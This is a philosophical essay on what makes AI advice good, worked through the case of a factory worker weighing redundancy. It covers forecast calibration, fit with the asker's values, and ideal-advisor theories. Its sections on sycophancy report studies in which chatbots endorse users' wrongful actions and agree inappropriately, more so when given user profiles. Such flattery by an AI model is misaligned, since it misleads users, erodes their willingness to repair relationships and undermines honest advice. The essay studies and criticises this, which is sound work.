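Höltgen argues that the reference class problem isn't a problem. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which describes a situation in simplified terms, such as "falling orders, new machines", and turns the description into a number. The number isn't a hidden property of Maria's plant, so Ada, Dan and Fay don't contradict each other about the plant. They use different methods, and people should choose the one they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

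Höltgen applies this to an example from Dawid. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat this figure as her own risk. Höltgen thinks she was, as long as she understood that it, like every other probability, depended on a model.

This is a good answer to which probability is the true one, but it helps Maria less in deciding what to do, because she still has to pick a method and she cares about a single plant. Höltgen largely accepts this. He thinks people should justify general policies instead of single actions, and that when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, it is too much to assume that the forecasts behind them will be calibrated. He argues that past calibration still gives some reason to trust the next forecast,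 but that it may be wise to be more risk-averse than usual. Although he disagrees with Hájek about what probabilities are, his advice to Maria would be much like Dawid's.

### When a record carries over to a new question

Höltgen also shows when past calibration is good evidence about other cases. Suppose a forecaster's average error over a population of questions is 20 percentage points. At most about 0.4% of all samples of 500 questions would show an average error below 5 points, so a good record on 500 questions is strong evidence about the population they came from. The result covers only the average forecast, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It also assumes that the sample is unbiased, and Maria's question was not drawn from the same population as the questions in a forecasting tournament.

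Her question may be about a different topic. Suppose a system gave each of 1,000 events a 70% chance. Of these, 900 concerned share prices and economic statistics, and 630 of them happened. The other 100 concerned plant closures, and only 50 of them happened. The overall frequency is 68%, which is well within what chance would produce if the system were perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts for closures were 20 points too high. Counting the closures separately would reveal this error, so a breakdown by topic is much more useful to Maria than an overall score.

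The time horizon matters too, since small errors add up. Suppose a plant has the same chance of closing every month. If that chance is 5%, the chance of closing within two years is 71%. If it is 2.5%, the two-year chance is 46%. A forecaster who confused the two would be wrong by only 2.5 points on each monthly forecast, which would hardly affect the Brier score, but by 25 points on Maria's question. Tests on questions that resolve within weeks or months can't rule out such errors.

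Another difficulty is selection. Workers may ask about their plant because they have heard a rumour. If such rumours are usually true, plants that workers ask about will close more often than similar plants in a test. If the rumours mostly reflect anxiety, the difference may disappear or reverse, and it is hard to say which without data.

The date on which someone checks the record can also bias it. Suppose a system gives each of 100 plants a 70% chance of closing within two years, and 70 of them do close, at a steady pace. After one year, 35 have closed and the other 65 are unresolved, because each could still close in the second year. Anyone who scores only the resolved forecasts will find that all 35 plants closed, and will conclude that the system is far too cautious, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

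Choosing between forecasts can mislead users even when every forecaster has a good record. Suppose Maria consults Ada, Dan and Fay, and always believes the highest of their original forecasts that a plant will close. For plants with steady orders and old machines, she would believe Fay's 60%, although 30% close. For plants with steady orders and new machines, she would believe Ada's 50%, although 10% close. The highest of the three figures isn't calibrated, even though all three forecasters are. The same can happen to someone who asks one chatbot several times and remembers the most alarming reply.

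Finally, a forecast can change what happens. One worker's private forecast will hardly affect a factory, but a popular chatbot may give the same figure to all her colleagues. If they believe it, the most skilled may leave, and the plant may close because of that. Write f(p) for the chance that the plant closes when everyone has heard a forecast of p. The forecast is accurate only if

f(p) = p.

Suppose the chance of a closure is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the chance people expect. If nobody expects a closure, the chance is 30%, and a forecaster tested in secret would be right to say so. But once everybody hears "30%", the chance rises to 45%. Only a forecast of 60% stays accurate after people hear it, because f(0.6) = 0.6.

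More than one such forecast may be possible. If a 20% forecast of closure keeps the workforce together and an 80% forecast drives it away, either could turn out to be accurate. A system that always gave 80% for plants like this would then be well calibrated, and so would one that always gave 20%, but the first would have helped to close 60 more plants in every hundred. Calibration can't show which system did more good.

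Forecasts can also prevent the outcomes they predict. If a ministry rescues every plant with a forecast above 50%, the high forecasts will look like false alarms, even though they prompted the rescues. The guarantees from Roth and colleagues don't cover these cases, since they assume that outcomes come from a fixed distribution that the forecasts don't affect.

### What Maria can conclude

Maria can reasonably start from 70% if the system has a good record on questions much like hers, meaning questions about factories, over about two years, from people who asked for similar reasons. She can expect about 70% of the plants in such forecasts to close, so people who plan on that basis will not be systematically too hopeful or too gloomy. But she can't conclude that her own plant has a 70% chance of closing regardless of what else is true of it.

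She should also adjust the figure if she knows something relevant that the system didn't take into account. Suppose the owner has just cancelled a repair contract, which is twice as likely at a plant that is going to close as at one that isn't. The odds of closure then double from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises the probability from 70% to about 82%. But if she had already mentioned the contract in her message, the 70% may already reflect it, and adjusting again would count it twice.

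The choice of reference class matters to her only if it could change her decision. If she would take the redundancy whenever the chance of closure was above 35%, then forecasts of 40%, 50% and 80% all lead to the same choice, and she doesn't need to know which forecaster picked the best class. If she would take it only above 60%, her decision depends on which class she uses, and she should find out more about the orders, the machines and the owner's other factories before the offer lapses.

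## Is good advice the advice that fits the asker's values and circumstances?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not settle what Maria should do. A colleague with the same 70% chance of losing his job might sensibly stay, because he is three years from retirement and hated school. On the fit standard, advice is good if it serves the asker's values in their circumstances, so advice that is good for Maria can be bad for her colleague.

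To apply the standard, an adviser needs to know the asker's values, beliefs and constraints. The constraints determine which options are open. The beliefs determine how well each option can be expected to serve each value. If wᵢ is the weight she gives to value i, and sᵢ(a) is how well option a should serve it, the option's total is

V(a) = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(a).

Advice to choose option a fits if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every other open option b. If two options tie for the highest value, advice to take either one fits.

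If Maria wrongly thinks the nursing course is free, advice based on that belief doesn't fit her actual circumstances, so a good adviser would correct her. How far such corrections should go, and whether the adviser should follow what a better-informed Maria would want, are separate questions.

### A worked example

Suppose Maria has three options and cares about a secure income, enjoyable work and time with her father. She scores each option out of 10 on each of these, and the percentages are the weights she gives them.

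| Option | Secure income (40%) | Enjoyable work (40%) | Time with her father (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain as a nurse in another city | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Stay at the plant | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Take redundancy and become a care assistant in town | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.2 |

The plant gets only 3 for secure income because she would give it 10 if it stayed open and 0 if it closed, and 0.3 × 10 = 3.

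Retraining scores higher, so the AI's advice fits. But suppose she realises that her father matters more to her and raises his share to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the other two considerations. Retraining's score falls to 5.9 and the care job's rises to 6.9, so advice to retrain no longer fits. The two options tie when her father's share is 30%.

A change in circumstances can have the same effect. If the weights are the original ones but the plant wins a contract that cuts the chance of closure from 70% to 20%, the secure-income score for staying rises to 8 and its total to 7.8, which beats retraining. Staying scores highest at these weights whenever the chance of closure is below 35%.

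Few people think in weighted sums, and some values don't trade off this way. If Maria believes that leaving her father would be wrong however much she earned, her belief works more like a constraint that rules out retraining than a low score for it.

The comparison of totals doesn't depend on how things turn out, unlike the comparison between Y(retrain) and Y(stay). Advice can fit the asker's values and circumstances and still end badly, for instance if the plant gets ten years of orders the week after she leaves.

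### Which parts can anyone check?

Much of the table rests on facts that Maria or an evaluator could look up: the course fees, the entry rules, the size of the redundancy payment and the distance to her father's house. Anyone can check the arithmetic too. If the course requires a science qualification she doesn't have, she can't retrain this year, and advice to start in the autumn doesn't fit her circumstances, whatever her values are.

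Nobody can look up how much weight each consideration has for Maria. She is the main authority on that, though she can be wrong about herself. If a reply mixes facts and weights in one smooth paragraph, she may not notice which parts to check and which to decide for herself.

### Can a model match its answers to someone's values?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to get the weights from a psychological questionnaire. Its 57 questions measure how much a person prioritises each of the 19 values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework, such as security, achievement and caring for others. From 959 Americans who had answered it, the researchers picked 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. They also had an AI model write 1,501 dilemmas that set two values against each other. Such conflicts seem common,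 since they appeared in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

Their method first works out which values matter to this person in this dilemma. For each value v it calculates

s(v) = u(v) × r(v),

where u(v) is how far the person rates v above or below their own average, and r(v) is 1 if the dilemma centrally involves v, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The two values with the highest results go into the model's instructions, along with relevant values that the person cares little about. Maria might rate tradition above everything else, but it would drop out if her question had nothing to do with tradition.

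Another AI model then rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking of values with the person's own. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| What the model was given | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 0.13 |
| The person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
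| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training on each value | 0.52 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, which is a reason to distrust advice that changes with them, such as financial advice that changes when only the user's stated gender changes. Supplying only the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them. These results come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the methods that need no extra training ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

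Users may find the improvement hard to notice. When 51 people rated replies on a six-point scale, they scored the selected values only 0.19 points stronger in the tailored replies than in ordinary ones. The method also worked less well for people who care most about power, status or achievement, perhaps because the model's training steers it towards cautious and caring answers. Maria's most ambitious colleague might therefore get replies that match his priorities less closely than her replies match hers.

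A more basic limitation is that the ratings cover only which values a reply expresses. A reply could emphasise financial security throughout and still recommend a course that Maria can't afford. To measure fit, an evaluator would also have to check whether the recommended option serves those values.

### When the values are unstable or about to change

The weights may depend on how someone asks about them. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% of another group did when they described it as certain to let 400 die.

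Something similar could happen to Maria. If an adviser asks whether she could bear to leave her father alone on weekday evenings, she may give his needs 40% of the weight. If the adviser asks whether weekend visits would be enough, she may give them 20%. The options tie at 30%, so the wording would determine which advice fits. If neither answer is more truly hers, there may be no fact about which option fits best. But the standard still works when different wordings lead to the same recommendation. If her answers were 15% and 25%, retraining would come first either way.

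A different problem is that people can stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Maria grew up hearing that people like her don't go to university, she may have lost interest in studying without deciding to. Advice to stay in factory work could then fit her values, but it would be odd to call that advice good if she holds those values only because her options were poor.

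Elster contrasted this unconscious process with deliberately learning to want less, as the Stoics recommended. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and an adviser who dismissed people's wishes as adaptive could justify almost any advice. Adapting can also be sensible. A footballer who injures his knee and comes to love coaching hasn't deceived himself. An adviser can at least find out whether Maria doesn't want to study or merely assumes that no college would take her. If she is assuming it, she can look at the entry rules and see whether her wishes change.

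Choices can also change what the chooser values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they now have vampire values, and the person deciding can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like. Paul thinks ordinary choices, such as whether to have a child, can present the same problem.

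Nursing is less drastic, but it might change Maria too. Suppose she now gives her father 40% of the weight but would give him 20% after three years on the wards. The care job scores higher by her present values, 6.9 to 5.9, but retraining scores higher by the values she would have as a nurse, 7.2 to 6.2.

Richard Pettigrew's reply, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is that she can take the values of both her present and her future selves into account. If her present values get a share α and her values as a nurse get the rest, retraining is worth

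α × 5.9 + (1 − α) × 7.2.

If the care job would leave her values as they are, its score is 6.9 whatever α is. Retraining then ranks first only if α is below about 23%. This makes the decision clearer, but it introduces another weight that nobody can look up. It also assumes that scores from two different selves share a scale.

Pettigrew thinks that although Maria doesn't know what nursing would be like, she can treat her future reaction as uncertain and estimate it from other people's reports. Paul objects to making such personal choices from evidence about others instead of from one's own point of view. Maria would also have to decide which retrained workers are enough like her, which is the reference class problem again.

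### Values that are mistaken or harm others

Suppose another worker asks how to take his redundancy money without his wife finding out. If secrecy matters most to him, instructions for hiding the money fit his values. A defender of the fit standard can add that advice must not wrong other people. That seems right, but judging whether advice wrongs someone requires a standard for moral answers, which fit doesn't provide.

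For the same reason, fit can't show whether the AI is right that Maria doesn't owe it to her father to stay. Leaving fits her values if she gives him 20% of the weight, but part of her question is whether 20% is enough. Her weights could settle that only if moral truth depended on each person's own standards, as some relativists think.

People's values can also harm the people who hold them. A worker might care so much about his brother's approval that he would ruin his health to keep it. Advice that helped him do so would fit his values, but many people would hesitate to call it good. Fit therefore seems to be at most part of what makes advice good, although it is a large part in ordinary cases where the asker's values are reasonable and the decision mainly affects her own life.

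### Fit and agreement

Advice agrees with Maria if it recommends the option she already favours, and it fits if it recommends the option that best serves her values. She revealed which option she favoured when she said she had always wanted to be a nurse. If her father has 40% of the weight in her decision, the care job fits better, though she may not want to hear that.

AI models seem to agree with people too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with human advisers. They measured how often each endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The test used three collections of text:

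- 3,027 general requests for advice, on which human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the authors' actions in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a signature, of which the models endorsed 47%.

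The 49% appears to be an average of the three results, which would make it a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now outdated, so rates for current models may differ.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

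People who got the affirming replies felt 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined dilemmas, and 25% more in the live chats. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing, respectively, to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the replies as better and trusted the models more. In the live chats, trust in the model's ability rose by 0.43 points and in its integrity by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

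Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly weaken its influence. Maria therefore can't assume that being sceptical of chatbots will protect her.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery rather than criticism. They are also better evidence of excessive agreement than of poor fit with users' values, because Cheng and colleagues compared the models' answers with other people's judgements, not with each user's values. Somebody with unusual values might reasonably reject a Reddit verdict. Still, most people value their friendships, so advice that makes them less willing to apologise when they are in the wrong probably serves their values badly.

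### When the model knows more about the user

An adviser needs to know something about Maria to give advice that fits her, but personal information can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They then gave five models ten scenarios based on posts by Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no information about the user, 30% of its replies didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Adding a short profile drawn from the student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

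Sometimes a good adviser should agree with the asker, for example if Maria says that three years is a long time to live without a full wage. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with something the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

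Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked at human ratings of the kind developers use to train models. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate. This weakens the common explanation that models flatter users because raters generally reward flattery, though the researchers didn't test this by training models on the ratings.

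Without a profile, inappropriate agreement was more common when the message suggested the user didn't want to hear objections (34%) than when the user seemed open to them (14%). Maria might therefore get a better answer if she says she would welcome disagreement. But the messages in the two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that this would work.

The risk extends to values. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for excessive personalization, includes questions in which users exaggerate their values in ways that invite agreement. If Maria wrote during a bad week that money means nothing to her, a system that stored the remark could later give her advice that fits her mood that week instead of her values.

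### Why feeling understood is weak evidence

Users may judge fit by whether the system seems to understand them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how such impressions develop. Over five days, 992 people each used one of three chatbots to discuss relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One chatbot kept no information about its users, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in.

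People who used either personalized chatbot felt that it knew them much better. But they didn't rate its replies as more appropriate or more useful, and they didn't feel closer to it. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and more competent, and felt closer to it, as the days went on. So even a chatbot that remembers nothing can come to seem more helpful, and Maria's growing confidence in a chatbot would not show that it had learned what she cares about.

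After the first conversation, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to take the advice. Learning about the user can't fully explain this, because the chatbot with summaries had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the chatbot's instructions to personalize may be responsible. They didn't measure whether the advice fitted anyone's values, so personalization may have improved the fit without users noticing, or made no difference to it.

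The feeling of being understood is useful evidence only if advice that fits produces it much more often than advice that merely flatters. Suppose 90% of people feel understood when the advice fits them and 80% feel understood when it only flatters them. If Maria thought the two were equally likely before she read the reply, feeling understood should raise her confidence that it fits from 50% to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

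These rates are invented, but the high trust in sycophantic models suggests that the real gap may also be small, or may even favour flattery. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask users whether a reply reflected their values, because other qualities of the reply could affect the users' ratings.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that replies matched to someone's values are likely to persuade that person more, whoever writes them and for whatever purpose. A college that sells nursing courses could use Maria's profile to present retraining as the obvious way to live by her values, even if the care job suited her better.

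## Is good advice what a better-informed version of the asker would want?

Advice that fits Maria's present values may still be bad for her if she holds some of those values only because she knows too little. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People may also not want something they would enjoy, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it. Many philosophers have therefore held that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew more. If that is right, an AI system should recommend what a better-informed Maria would want.

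The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed an influential version of this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind and reasons about them without mistakes. Nobody praises or criticises the desire, so only facts and logic can change it. Suppose Maria's wish to become a nurse comes mostly from a hospital drama she watched as a girl. If the wish faded once she had pictured the night shifts and the dying patients often enough, it would fail Brandt's test. If it survived, Brandt would call it rational despite its origin.

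### Railton's ideal advisor

Learning all the facts could change people so much that their new desires would not suit them as they are now. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The informed self would want to tackle a hard mathematical problem, but that desire has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

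Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this result by changing the question. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and never makes a mistake about how to achieve an aim. What A+ wants for herself doesn't matter. Roughly,

X is good for a person, A, if and only if A+, a better-informed version of A, would want A to want X, supposing A+ were in A's place.

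On an ideal advisor account, good advice is what a better-informed version of the asker would want. Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but he would still want Lonnie to want them instead of milk.

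Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want, and they also help explain how people fare. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless however sure he is that milk was the right choice.

### Why the ideal self should advise and not set an example

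Railton's advisor recommends what A should do, which may differ from what A+ would do. The philosopher Michael Smith showed why this matters with the example of a man who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash. He is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A calm, fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry man walks over, he may well lose control and hit his opponent, so the calm version would advise him to leave the court.

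In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) calls the two views the example model and the advice model. On the example model, people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On Smith's advice model, they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise them to do.

The example model seems to commit what philosophers call the conditional fallacy, which is defining something by what would be true under a condition that would change the thing itself. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* illustrates it with a person who has reason to gather information. Maria has good reason to spend a day on a hospital ward before her redundancy offer lapses. A fully informed Maria has no such reason, because she already knows what the ward is like. The example model would therefore imply that the actual Maria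 has no reason to go either, which is absurd. The advice model avoids this problem because the informed Maria can recommend a visit that she doesn't need herself.

Johnson replies that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. He adds that if reasons depend on advice, they lose the connection to motivation that Smith's theory was meant to explain. His objection matters for theories of what a reason is, but much less for Maria, who has asked for advice.

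### What Maria's advisor would have to know

On this account, an AI's advice is reliable to the extent that it matches what the askers' ideal advisors would recommend. Counting only exact matches is a little crude. Railton thinks the ideal advisor, A+, could rank the options. An evaluator who knew the ranking could then treat the second-best of ten options as a near miss and the worst as a serious failure.

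For Maria, the procedure would go like this:

1. Maria-Plus starts out as Maria, with her memories, temperament, health and attachments.
2. She learns the facts about each path. These include the plant's orders, the size of the redundancy payment, how many students like Maria finish the nursing course, what nurses and care assistants earn, and how her father's illness is likely to progress.
3. She learns what each life would feel like. As a nurse, Maria would see patients die, make friends on the ward and ring her father from a rented room. If she stayed, she would spend ordinary evenings with him but might work for years under the threat of closure.
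4. She learns how each life would change Maria, including which tastes she could acquire and which she never would.
5. She corrects any mistakes in Maria's reasoning, such as counting the redundancy payment as both savings and income.
6. She asks what she would want if she had to become the actual Maria again, with Maria's nerves, savings and incomplete knowledge.

The last step can change the recommendation. Maria-Plus could pass any entrance exam tomorrow, but if Maria panics in exams, the best advice for her may be to take an evening class first.

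A single correction can also change which option comes first. In the table of Maria's options in the section on fit, nursing scored 9 out of 10 for enjoyable work and 7.2 in total, compared with 6.2 for the care job in town. If Maria-Plus knows that Maria would find nursing only a 6 for enjoyment, its total falls to 6.0 and the care job comes first. The two jobs tie if nursing scores 6.5 for enjoyment. An AI system that accepted Maria's guess of 9 would give advice that fits what she told it but differs from what her advisor would say.

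It also matters whether Maria-Plus knows the future. If she knows the plant will survive, she may tell Maria to stay. By that standard, an AI that advised retraining because of a well-founded 70% chance of closure would have failed, although it made good use of what anyone could have known. If Maria-Plus knows only what people could find out now, the same advice may succeed. This second version is fairer for grading an adviser, though the version that knows the future is better for deciding what would turn out best for Maria.

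Maria-Plus does not settle what Maria owes her father on either version. Railton's account covers only what he calls non-moral good, and he accepts that some people's good may include things that others find wrong or repulsive. The next section discusses impartial observers and collective deliberation, the usual candidates for settling moral questions.

### Could one mind compare the lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised similar doubts. Both question whether any single mind could take in all the lives a person might lead and then compare them.

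Descriptions of the lives may not be enough, because people seem to learn some things only by experience. The advisor would then have to live each life. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's forum summary of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways of doing this. One advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, but earlier lives then affect later ones. In Sobel's example, nobody can experience a kiss as a first kiss after many others. The other advisor forgets each life before starting the next, so earlier lives don't affect later ones. But if she judges each life while she has forgotten the rest, her judgements at different times may conflict.

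Rosati's argument concerns character. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A person can normally appreciate either life fully only if she already has the right character for it. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so much like a chameleon that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Maria-Plus might have this problem too, because she would need to appreciate the ward like an experienced nurse and the town like a daughter who never wanted to leave.

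Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments work only against accounts that require an advisor to know everything about the options, so they wouldn't apply to an advisor who knew as much as Maria could know. Gwern likewise thinks Sobel's argument depends on requiring that an advisor never make mistakes, and suspects that no moral system could meet that requirement.

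Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa instead try to keep the full comparison. Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they compare flavours of ice cream. Tupa doubts that an advisor needs to have lived a life to judge it, because he thinks knowing facts about it is enough.

Norlin's reply seems the most useful for advice, because Maria has three options and doesn't need a ranking of every life she might have led. But limiting what the advisor knows doesn't entirely remove the problem, since nursing could still leave her with a different view of what matters than staying in town would.

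Sobel also worries that the limits an ideal advisor escapes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Three years without a full wage matter a lot to Maria because she has only one life and modest savings. An advisor who remembered hundreds of lives might barely notice three years. Railton can answer that the advisor has to imagine being back in Maria's place, where three years would again be a long time. Murphy thinks theories that require the advisor to know less may avoid the criticism altogether.

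### Would there be only one verdict?

Even if someone could hold all the facts in mind, different ways of presenting them might produce different desires. David Velleman raised this problem for Brandt in 1988. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, but the same fact can be pictured vividly in several ways. Maria could look at a photograph of her father eating alone, read how many evenings a year he would spend by himself, or listen to a recording of him boasting to a neighbour about his daughter the nurse. All three could be accurate, and each might leave her with a different wish. It is hard to see what would make one of them the correct way to be fully informed.

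Railton discusses a related worry about the order in which someone learns things. He points out that people often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. Someone could get from ignorance to full information through a long series of such changes, and the end point would be definite if the order made no difference. Railton admits that this is "a big 'if'". He also suggests that people who come to share more beliefs tend to share more desires, which would help make the result definite. If A+ still found several options equally appealing, he would say that more than one option is best for A.

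Suppose there were ten equally good ways to inform Maria, and she would recommend retraining after seven of them and the care job after three. There might be no single right answer, so this split would not give retraining a 70% chance of being right. A reader of Gwern's summary proposes treating the two lives as incomparable in such cases. An evaluator could then accept either recommendation, but the more often this happened, the less useful the standard would be for distinguishing good advice from bad.

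Loeb (1995) questions how much information should count. Learning everything relevant could take someone lifetimes, and further facts might keep changing the verdict. Brandt limited the information to what was available at the time, but Loeb thinks this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. For example, an advisor who knew only the medicine of 1900 might have seen nothing wrong with cigarettes, even though they were already bad for smokers. This is a strong objection to Brandt's limit in a theory of what is good for people. The limit is more defensible as a way of grading advice, since a doctor in 1900 couldn't have known that cigarettes were harmful.

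### Why should Maria care what her advisor wants?

Loeb thinks that two intuitions make these theories attractive, but that no single theory can accommodate both. One is that what is good for people must be able to move them. The other is that people can be badly wrong about their own good, like someone who wants to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains poison. The two might conflict because the more an advisor learns, the better she can correct Maria's mistakes, but the less she may resemble Maria. Velleman similarly asked why the desires that Brandt's procedure would produce should have any authority over a person who has different desires.

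Rosati develops this objection with the example of someone who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her ideal advisor must have empathy to understand what her friends feel. But if she has none herself, the advisor's wish that she be kinder may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

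Shemmer gives a harder case, in which a person's informed self converts to a religion. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it, and the informed self now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual person to convert for that reason alone.

Rosati isn't sure how much her objection shows. She thinks an informed self can have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that made the person want more information. She also complains that these accounts identify people with their current motives and ignore their ideals about who to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting those ideals among a person's motives. Sarch (2010) rejects the assumption behind Rosati's objection, that something can be good for people only if they are capable of caring about it, because he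 sees no good argument for it.

Railton argues from ordinary experience that people who wonder whether a desire is a good one usually suspect that they know too little. If they became convinced that with full knowledge they would not want to have the desire, they would probably count this against acting on it. That seems true of Maria's question about nursing, because she wants to know what she would be getting into. It is less convincing for the conversion, where the disagreement isn't about any fact she lacks. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on a similar view, argues that hypothetical selves can't settle what to value unless people choose to let them.

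An advisor might also have the wrong attitude to the person she advises. Sobel suggested in 1994 that an ideal advisor might despise the actual person for being so limited, and might even wish that person dead. Or she might not care about the person. Shemmer compares her to a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wish shows what he wants, not what is good for the neighbour. If Maria-Plus wanted a life of leisure for herself and one of hard work for Maria, we would suspect her of malice.

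The obvious solution, requiring the advisor to be benevolent, would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards Maria means wanting what is good for her, and "good for her" is what the account is supposed to define. Shemmer therefore considers requiring instead that the advisor be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone Maria has reason to trust. This would exclude advice that rested on contempt or on an optional conversion. But he thinks even the best version of Railton's account conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

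Railton's wording offers a way to avoid relying on Maria-Plus's benevolence. She has to say what she would want if she were about to be in Maria's place, and even a selfish person cares about a life she is about to lead. This answers the charge of indifference fairly well, but Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside her present desires completely. If Maria-Plus thought life as Maria was beneath her, she might still prefer not to live it.

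The circularity matters less for an AI standard than for a definition of well-being. An evaluator who already has a rough idea of what it means to wish Maria well can ask what a well-informed friend would tell her. The answer won't explain what well-being is, but it could still be the right advice.

### Why improve the asker at all?

David Enoch argued in 2005 that these theories have no good reason to imagine improved people. He draws an analogy with repairing a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch will show it more accurately. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and there would be no reason to repair it. Similarly, Enoch thinks, giving Maria more information makes sense if there is an independent truth about her good that she would then see more clearly. But many defenders of these theories are subjectivists,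 who believe that her desires make things good for her. They seem to have no reason to replace her actual desires with the ones she would have under better conditions.

Enoch considers the reply that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. He objects that it is ad hoc to adjust a theory until it gives the answers one wanted. Sobel doubts that this is why anyone appeals to informed desires. He argues that it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want that nobody hoping to rig the results would choose this method.

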